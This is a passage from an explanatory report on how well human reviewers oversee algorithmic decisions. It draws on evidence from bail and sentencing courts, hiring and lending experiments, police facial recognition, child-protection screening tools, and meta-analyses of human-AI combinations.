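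That conclusion is too strong for many uses that oversight laws cover. A reviewer who is less accurate than the algorithm overall may still have information that it lacks, such as a letter that a claimant sent last week. Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Skitka's students had an easy check, gauges that were always right, and missed errors because they did not use it. Bainbridge's argument applies where the reviewer has no comparable check. A clerk who sees only the data behind a risk score, and has no better way of combining them than the algorithm, cannot tell a wrong score from one that is surprising but correct, however hard they concentrate.

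Bainbridge thought that if people must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer would have to use methods and a speed they can follow, even if these are not the most efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to where the disagreement begins. Making the system easier to follow in this way gives up some of the performance that justified buying it.

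### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

Reviewers in these examples did not know which outputs were wrong. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran an experiment in which people knew in advance what was wrong with the advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

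The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to return. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted from an applicant's characteristics whether they would do well. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

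In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals from the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair model's advice and 477 had the generic model's. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on its model might lead them to discriminate, and assured the fair group that relying on theirs would not. Both groups saw how their model weighted each characteristic and graded each applicant.

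The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the model put one applicant two grades ahead of the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following either model throughout than they did by making their own choices.

This weak influence still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic model, it turned into discrimination against women, and Italian applicants lost out too. A person who overrules a biased system nearly half the time can still discriminate if the system's remaining influence always pushes in the same direction.

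Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they saw algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, and not automation bias. The low rate of agreement supports them, but the shift against women would concern a regulator either way. Pay could also explain why participants treated the two models equally. The researchers paid for performance, and the generic model predicted performance somewhat better (92% accuracy compared with 85% in the banking scenario, though without a separate test set). A participant who wanted to earn more had no reason to discount its advice for being unfair.

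The interviews suggest that the same incentive exists at work. Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for interviews and small workshops, where they repeated part of the experiment while thinking aloud. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They thought they were better than software at judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, but their account would explain why a warning about discrimination had so little effect.

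These professionals had most of what Article 14 of the AI Act requires. They knew the system's main flaw, saw an interpretation of its output and were free to disregard it, though most would have earned more by following it. The Joint Research Centre concludes in the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

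### Facial recognition in London

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) shows how officers in the street handled wrong outputs from live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. According to The Register (2019), Fussey and Murray had access to the force's last six trials, between June 2018 and February 2019. The software suggested 42 matches. The Enfield Independent, a local newspaper, reports that 16 of these were dismissed at once and that checks confirmed only eight as correct.

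Officers treated 26 matches as credible, more than three times as many as proved right. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, concludes from Fussey and Murray's work that officers assumed the system identified suspects correctly three times as often as it did.

The officers did not simply obey the software, though. If every unconfirmed match was wrong, 34 of the 42 were wrong and officers rejected 16 of them, a detection rate of 47%. That is a useful check when four in five matches are false, but up to 18 wrong matches still got past the officers reviewing them. The false-override rate is unknown because officers did not establish the identity of the people whose matches they had dismissed. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that the force attacked the findings.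 The sample of 42 matches is also too small for a precise estimate.

Officers may have confused two measures of accuracy. A system can judge almost every face correctly and still be wrong about most of the matches it reports, like the camera in the previous section. An officer who has heard only how often it judges faces correctly will be far too confident in any given match.

### Do explanations help?

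Many proposals try to solve these problems by adding explanations to the algorithm's advice. Walter describes an online experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton in 2022, in which some participants received a simple explanation of the biased algorithm advising them. More of them identified the bias than participants without the explanation, but their decisions were no better on average. Walter takes this to mean that recognising a poor recommendation and correcting it are separate skills. He also cites Alufaisan and colleagues (2021), who concluded that whether an explanation improves a decision depends on other factors.

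Similarly, participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how much the generic model's grades depended on gender and still used those grades. Explanations did not make people significantly more accurate in Benk and Miller's word puzzles either.

An explanation describes how the algorithm reached its output, not whether the output is right. It helps a reviewer who can compare it with something they know independently. If a benefits tool gives a missing payslip as the reason for a refusal and the payslip is in the file, the caseworker can see the mistake. If the tool gives 14 weighted variables as the reason, the caseworker learns something about how the tool works but very little about the claimant.

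Feedback did better in the experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter. Participants who learned how their past decisions had turned out made better decisions and were better at identifying bias. Walter recommends feedback for settings where the task, algorithm, data and person all stay the same. He is describing his own experiment, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Feedback is also hardest to provide for some of the gravest decisions. A court can find out whether a released defendant committed a crime, but not what a jailed one would have done.

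### Selective trust

Some researchers dispute the idea that reviewers defer to machines indiscriminately. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) examined public-sector decisions and distinguished automation bias from "selective adherence" to algorithmic advice. Gaudeul and colleagues cite this study among several in which people rely on AI selectively, depending on whether it supports what they already believe. They also cite Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), who found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment.

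Human review can be more useful when reviewers trust an algorithm selectively rather than blindly. A caseworker who doubts any score that conflicts with what they saw on a home visit is using the kind of independent information an effective reviewer needs. Walter cites a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) in which decision-makers in a real workplace overruled many erroneous algorithmic recommendations.

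Selective reviewers are least likely to question the errors they would have made themselves. Many algorithms learn from past human decisions, so their mistakes can reflect the same prejudices held by the staff who check them. If a fraud tool wrongly flags foreign-born claimants, a caseworker who already suspects such claimants of fraud will find those flags plausible, and may question correct flags on other claimants.

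Gaudeul and colleagues write that professionals followed the generic model's advice more often when it matched their own preferences. Their data give only limited support to the stronger claim that AI advice amplifies prejudice. People's stated preferences affected their choices to the same extent with the fair model, the generic model and no AI.

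## When reviewers overrule correct outputs

Reviewers can also do harm by trusting an algorithm too little. When the algorithm is accurate, wrongly overriding even a small share of its correct outputs can cancel the benefit of review. These mistakes can also be hard to see. If a judge jails someone whom a risk tool correctly rated as safe, nothing happens afterwards to reveal the error, whereas a mistaken release becomes visible when the person commits a crime.

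### Losing trust after an error

In experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to stake their pay on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the algorithm make forecasts, including some that missed, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

A wrong forecast is a reason to abandon a forecaster only if the alternative is wrong less often, and these participants could see that it was not. Reviewers at work may get an even more distorted picture, because people complain about wrong outputs and rarely mention correct ones. In a follow-up published in 2018, the same researchers found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting staff override an algorithm may therefore help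 an organisation get them to use it at all.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. They could make this comparison because they could see how the hires turned out at work, but courts rarely get such feedback on the people they jail.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a way around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025). A 2023 working paper gives the details. They examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020.

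Judges received a report on each defendant that scored the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and recommended release or detention. The report also contained information that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

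The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of "misconduct", meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Researchers can therefore judge the overrides by a single standard, but they can observe misconduct only among the people whom judges released. If a judge jails a man whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the man would have missed court or been arrested again. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Here, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have done worse than the algorithm, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every jailed defendant.

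The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges were much more lenient than others. Angelova and colleagues used these differences to estimate how often defendants would misbehave if all of them were released. For the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a straight line through the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%, compared with 14.7% when they applied the same procedure to all defendants.

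They repeated this at a range of cut-offs to find the misconduct rate the algorithm would produce at any release rate. They could then compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. A judge who released 90%, for example, was compared with an algorithm that released the 90% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is more lenient therefore does as well as the algorithm, and a judge does better or worse only by choosing different people to release. In signal detection terms, the method measures how well the reviewer tells cases apart, separately from the reviewer's threshold.

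### Nine judges in ten

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 percentage points). On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating the decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, compared with 15.9% among those whom judges released. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the defendants judges detained were less likely to commit misconduct if released than the ones they let go. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the gap could be due to chance.

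The same gap explains the paper's remark that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate. The number of incidents would probably rise, though. Judges released 83% of defendants, which led to about 132 cases of misconduct per 1,000 defendants. Releasing all 1,000 would lead to about 147, but 170 more people would be free.

The main finding is more robust. It barely changed when the researchers counted only new arrests, or weighted offences by their cost to society. When they divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge's record in the first half of the period predicted their record in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise), so the differences between judges are unlikely to be luck.

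The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Those who beat it on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial disparities in release. Human checks can thus improve on an algorithm even in a court where they usually do harm. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in social policy, also projects that people and an algorithm together would do better than automation.

### What the better judges do differently

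The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10%. Angelova and colleagues instead labelled a judge "high-skill" if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This generous definition probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. As a group, though, the high-skill judges beat the algorithm by 1.5 percentage points, while the low-skill judges did 3.5 points worse than it.

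The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so the court could not have used override rates to identify which judges to trust. The groups' release rates were also nearly identical at every score. Experience, gender, race, political party and a past as a prosecutor did not predict skill. The only significant predictor was a history in law enforcement, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill.

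The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The predicted decisions would have given the two groups almost the same misconduct rates. High-skill judges did better than their predicted decisions, and low-skill judges did worse. Compared with high-skill judges, low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct.

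Of the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and less on demographics such as race. They were also more likely to release people under supervision or on condition of drug treatment, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision or treatment itself prevents misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from changing what defendants do after release, not from better prediction.

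### Vivid cases

Low-skill judges also reacted more strongly to dramatic events that gave them little information about the next defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Release rates in unrelated cases fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts and were back to normal by the fourth. They fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and did not change significantly among high-skill judges.

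Most of the extra detentions were of people the algorithm had recommended releasing. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly changed for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants did not fall noticeably, so the extra detentions were not concentrated among the dangerous ones. The researchers attribute this to the "availability" heuristic, the tendency to judge something more likely when an example comes easily to mind.

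Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that the result could also reflect judges' fear of bad press after seeing a colleague's decision go badly wrong. High-skill judges faced the same press and did not react, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they may be less sensitive to criticism, and the estimates for the two groups are too imprecise to rule much out.

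### Who takes the blame in Kentucky

Albright's own study concerns blame more directly. From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used a single checklist to score each arrested person's risk of misconduct from 0 to 24. A pretrial officer telephoned a judge, described the case and could report whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring method did not change.

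This allowed Albright to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of a recommendation. The risk levels were already available to judges, so the recommendations should have changed nothing if they influenced judges only by telling them the risk. Instead, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

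The law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that they had already used it in about 80% of cases, and adjusts for the rest. After this adjustment, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 30–40% from a base of 16% among cases just below the cut-off for high risk, or about five or six more defendants in every hundred.

Albright explains this with a model in which judges care about their reputations. A judge who sets no money bail looks careless if the defendant commits a crime, while setting money bail carries little risk because nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. The selective labels problem therefore shields judges from blame for needless detention, in addition to making research harder. A recommendation to be lenient reduces the reputational risk of leniency, because the judge can point to the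 legislature if the defendant commits a crime. Albright cites reports of New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

The experiment shows that recommendations do more than convey risk, but it did not measure blame. Judges had to give a reason to depart from the recommendation, even if they only said "flight risk" on the phone, and some may have followed it to avoid the trouble. Others may have taken the law as a statement of what the public wanted. Judges still imposed money bail on roughly half of the people for whom the law recommended against it.

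Fear of blame can also push reviewers towards following a harsh recommendation. Albright reports that some medical professionals hesitate to depart from an algorithm's recommendation because they fear liability. One, a school therapist, asked how anyone could let a person go after an algorithm had rated them high risk. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement almost never overrode their tool when it recommended detention, and suggests that they may have lacked independence. A reviewer who behaves this way has a false-override rate near zero but catches almost no needless detentions.

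### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, judged the algorithm less favourably. They analysed 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to impose cash bail or release the person on a signature. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which New Jersey's courts also use. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw its scores and recommendation.

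Randomisation lets researchers compare the judge with and without the tool, even though some outcomes are unseen. Both halves should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Even without knowing the total, researchers can tell that if the judge releases two more of these people per hundred with the tool than without it, two fewer per hundred face needless cash bail. The tool never made decisions by itself, so the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits for comparisons with the tool alone.

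The judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation. But seeing it did not significantly change the overall error rate, the share of people who faced needless cash bail, or the share who were released and later rearrested.

The tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, without missing significantly fewer people who went on to commit a new crime. The judge comes out clearly ahead if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed rearrest. At lower ratios the comparison is inconclusive, and the tool does not come out clearly ahead under any weighting the researchers tried. The abstract's claim that replacing the judge gives "worse classification performance" holds for total errors only if needless bail counts for more than a missed rearrest. Results were similar when the judge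 had seen the tool's recommendation, so here a human check did prevent one kind of error, needless cash bail.

These are interim results from around 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them to illustrate their method. They also asked Llama 3, an open-weight language model that newer ones have since overtaken, to decide the same cases from the same inputs, and it too was harsher than the judge.

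| | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | Apparently one |
| Share the algorithm releases | Same as the judge's | Set by the tool's own cut-off |
| Bad outcome | Missed court date or new arrest | New arrest |
| Treatment of unseen outcomes | Extrapolation across judges | Randomisation, with upper and lower limits for the tool alone |
| Judge compared with algorithm | 90% of judges do worse | Judge imposes less needless cash bail |

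The difference in cut-offs probably matters most. Suppose a tool ranks defendants better than a judge does, but recommends cash bail for 30% of them while the judge imposes it on 20%. The tool may well cause more needless bail than the judge at its own cut-off, but less if it also recommended bail for 20%. The Wisconsin trial therefore shows what would have happened if the county had replaced the judge with this tool at this cut-off, but not that the judge was better at telling dangerous people from safe ones. Whether to replace the judge with a particular tool and cut-off is closer to the choice a government faces.

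The Wisconsin result may also reflect one unusually good judge, since the paper refers to "the same human judge" deciding with and without the tool. In the mid-Atlantic city, one in ten judges beat the algorithm. Unlike the Wisconsin study, the city study cannot show whether the algorithm's advice improved judges' decisions, because every judge saw it.

### When "correct" depends on the judge's aims

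A recommendation to jail or release someone depends on a risk prediction and a cut-off, and the prediction does not determine the cut-off. Kentucky's legislature recommended leniency for scores below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. A judge who imposed money bail on someone with a score of 10 disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to accept, but may have agreed with the prediction.

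Sentencing makes this harder because judges may pursue several aims at once. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which gives judges a risk score for some offenders and recommends alternatives to prison for those at low risk. Judges changed their sentences in response, but the researchers detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, the judges overrode 57% of the recommendations to divert someone from prison and 27% of the recommendations against it.

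Some of these overrides had practical causes. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, reports that some judges had no training in the tool and others had no diversion programme to send people to. But in a 2019 working paper, Doleac and Stevenson found that judges were also systematically lenient to young defendants, who had high scores because young people reoffend more often. They link this leniency to a long-standing practice of treating youth as a reason for a milder sentence.

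Suppose a judge diverts from prison a 19-year-old with a high risk score, and he reoffends. A researcher who measures only reoffending would count the override as an error. But a judge who believes that young people deserve less punishment could accept that risk and make the same decision again. Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that if judges had always followed the recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison, but young defendants would have received longer sentences. Whether the judges' discretion made sentencing worse depends partly on how much weight one gives each result.

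Judges' other aims cannot excuse every override. Leniency to the young does not explain why judges refused diversion to so many people whom the tool rated low-risk. A legislature that wants milder sentences for young offenders could also build that into the recommendations by setting a higher cut-off for them. Judges would then have less reason to depart from the tool, and researchers could more easily tell which of the remaining overrides were mistakes. Angelova and colleagues could measure the bail judges' mistakes because the law had already limited those judges to a single aim.

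## When people and algorithms together beat either alone

A judge who chooses better than an algorithm may simply be a good judge, and the court might then do without the algorithm. Supporters of human-oversight mandates usually hope for more, namely that a person and an algorithm will make up for each other's weaknesses. This is complementarity, in which the two together do better than the better of the two alone. If H is the person's accuracy alone, A the algorithm's and C that of the combination, complementarity requires

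C > max(H, A).

A weaker claim is that the person does better with the algorithm than without it (C > H). In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this "human augmentation" and call complementarity "human-AI synergy".

They describe an experiment in which people judged either hotel reviews, some of them fake, or photographs of birds, with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. The advice helped them a lot, but the AI alone would have done better. On birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 photographs.

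A company that compared only assisted and unassisted staff would count both results as successes. It can use that comparison to decide whether to buy the tool, but it also has to measure the tool alone to find out whether the tool needs a reviewer.

### The average across 106 experiments

Vaccaro and her colleagues searched three academic databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and followed citations to and from the papers they accepted. A paper qualified only if it reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. Those 74 papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several conditions or measures.

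The researchers measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average g of −0.23.

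| Experiments | Combination compared with the better partner (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered most. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but the arithmetic of review is consistent with it.

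This is a problem for human-oversight mandates. When an agency buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, the experiments suggest that the staff will do better with it than they did before, but worse than the algorithm would alone.

The average is a poor guide to any particular office, though, because 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and her colleagues also acknowledge that many experiments measured only overall accuracy, so those experiments could not show whether people prevented rare but disastrous errors.

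### Newer studies with generative AI

The search ended in June 2023, so it missed most experiments with generative AI. There was some reason to expect better results from later work. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since published a second synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), limited to generative AI. AI agents found the studies, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments).

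The size of the loss is uncertain. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and a second AI system disagreed with 17% of the decisions about which papers to include, mostly where it could not open the full text. But two largely separate sets of studies, covering different kinds of AI, both show a loss, so there is little sign that newer systems have made it normal for people and AI together to beat either alone.

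### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Experiments with crowdworkers may underestimate how well experienced staff who know their cases perform. The best evidence about such staff comes from child protection, beginning with a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores each report of child neglect or abuse from 1 to 20, using county records about the family. The hotline worker who took the call can look at the same records and decides whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk of the county removing a child from home is high enough, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

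After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a fault caused database queries to return zeros for some of the tool's inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports with the correct inputs and compared them with the scores workers saw. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

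Workers made up for many of the scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. Families who should have had the mandatory flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The visits supported the workers' concern. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

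Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the families that the fault had wrongly flagged for mandatory investigation, but they also declined 34% of all flagged families. If a wrong flag counts as an error, the detection rate was 43%, and the false-override rate was a little under 34% unless wrong flags were very common. Some of the false overrides may have been good decisions, because the score measures long-term risk and workers also have to judge the current allegation.

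De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, so they seem to have corrected the scores without realising that the software had malfunctioned. They judged each family on the call and the records, independently of the score. However, they did not simply ignore the tool. After it was introduced, the share of families deserving the mandatory flag who were investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

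### Racial gaps with and without the tool

Workers in the same county also investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than the tool alone would have. Cheng and colleagues reported this in 2022, and the same team repeated the analysis when the county supplied corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give these rates for reports on which workers had discretion:

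| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (projected) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers prevented the tool from widening the gap, but the county's gap stayed almost the same as before. The projection assumes that the county would investigate every family the tool rated high-risk, which would mean many more investigations than workers did. A different cut-off might produce a different gap.

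A narrower gap also does not show that the decisions were better. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it (51.0% vs. 46.5%). With the corrected data it was less accurate (48.4% vs. 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also object to the measure because it scores workers only on the outcomes the tool was built to predict, while workers have to consider other things too. The Allegheny studies therefore show that staff can catch errors and resist a disparity, but not whether staff and tool together were more accurate than either alone.

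### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills, describes a trial in a large Colorado county that measured what happened to 4,681 children reported to the county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random group of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's removal from home within two years, which they were free to ignore.

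Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six outcomes before the trial, but not the method of combining them.

When the score was available, the teams investigated different families, but not more families overall or more of those with high scores. They also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the teams from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use. Most of the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their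 notes.

This is good evidence that the algorithm helped the social workers. The evidence that the workers improved on the algorithm is weaker, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score, and the trial could not leave decisions to the algorithm. Grimon and Mills projected the results of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the score did better than this projection, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their claim of complementarity rests on that comparison, so it is plausible but unproven.

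### What the successful reviewers had

In both counties, staff had the content of the call, while the algorithm's score came from past records. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had extra information, but most of them used it badly, so extra information alone is not enough for people to improve on an algorithm.

The errors in Allegheny County were also easy to check. A worker who opened the file could see a history of earlier reports that the faulty query had recorded as a zero. Like the reliable gauges in Skitka's flight simulator, the records gave people a way to catch the tool's errors, but here the workers looked at them. But if a tool had the right inputs and gave slightly too much weight to a parent's old conviction, nothing in the file would show that the score was wrong.

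Time and authority probably mattered too. De-Arteaga and her colleagues credit the workers' opportunity to inspect the records and their freedom to disagree, which the workers used even when the screen displayed "mandatory". In Colorado, a quarter of the discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, much longer than the typical bail hearing. The Allegheny workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired afterwards would do as well, and Bainbridge's argument about fading skills is a reason to doubt it.

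Neither study varied any of these conditions, so they don't show which are necessary. An agency that wants similar results would be wise to provide all of them, though that would cost far more than adding an "approve" button.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Some researchers have tried to recreate this independence through software design. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt a quick decision and push the person to reason about it. They asked 199 online workers to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

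Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence level. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Another group had no AI.

| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
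| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs raised the share of the AI's errors that people corrected from 8% to 27%, a medium-to-large effect (d = 0.66; d, like g, is measured in standard deviations). People still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than participants who never saw its suggestions.

Overall accuracy hardly changed (d = 0.03). Judging from the averages, accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to about 67%, which offset nearly all of the gain on questions it got wrong. The extra thinking made people more likely to reject good advice as well as bad. Since the AI alone was right 75% of the time, every group using it would have done better by copying its answers.

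The forcing designs had other drawbacks. Participants rated them as more complex, and people tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the system more. On the full task, which included choosing the best substitute, the designs significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Waiting 30 seconds per file would add two and a half hours to a day of 300 files.

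Results from committing to an answer first did not differ significantly from those of the other two forcing designs, so the experiment gives it no particular support. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which it improved decisions, but it failed to improve oversight in the medical-diagnosis experiment described above. It may be worth using where missed errors are much more harmful than false overrides, because the forcing designs reduced the former but increased the latter.

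### Dividing the work

Another approach is to give the person and the algorithm different parts of the task. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 synthesis assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain over the better of the two alone was not statistically significant (g = 0.22). In the 2026 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when they divided the labour to some extent (p = 0.031). They treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

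Roughly speaking, the Colorado tool summarised family history and the team judged the allegation. The county deliberately limited the algorithm's inputs, partly to remind workers that their own expertise mattered. Grimon and Mills suggest that such limits could be essential for people and algorithms to do better together than either would alone. This is a conjecture, because the trial did not test a version with more data.

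Withholding data from the algorithm guarantees that the person has something to add, but it may also make the algorithm less accurate. If an algorithm that used the text of the allegation could outperform the team and the present tool together, the county would have achieved complementarity by using a weaker algorithm. That could still be the best arrangement where the law requires a person to decide anyway. Otherwise, the county would need to test the stronger algorithm alone before concluding that the team improves on it.

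## Approval without review in public agencies and insurance

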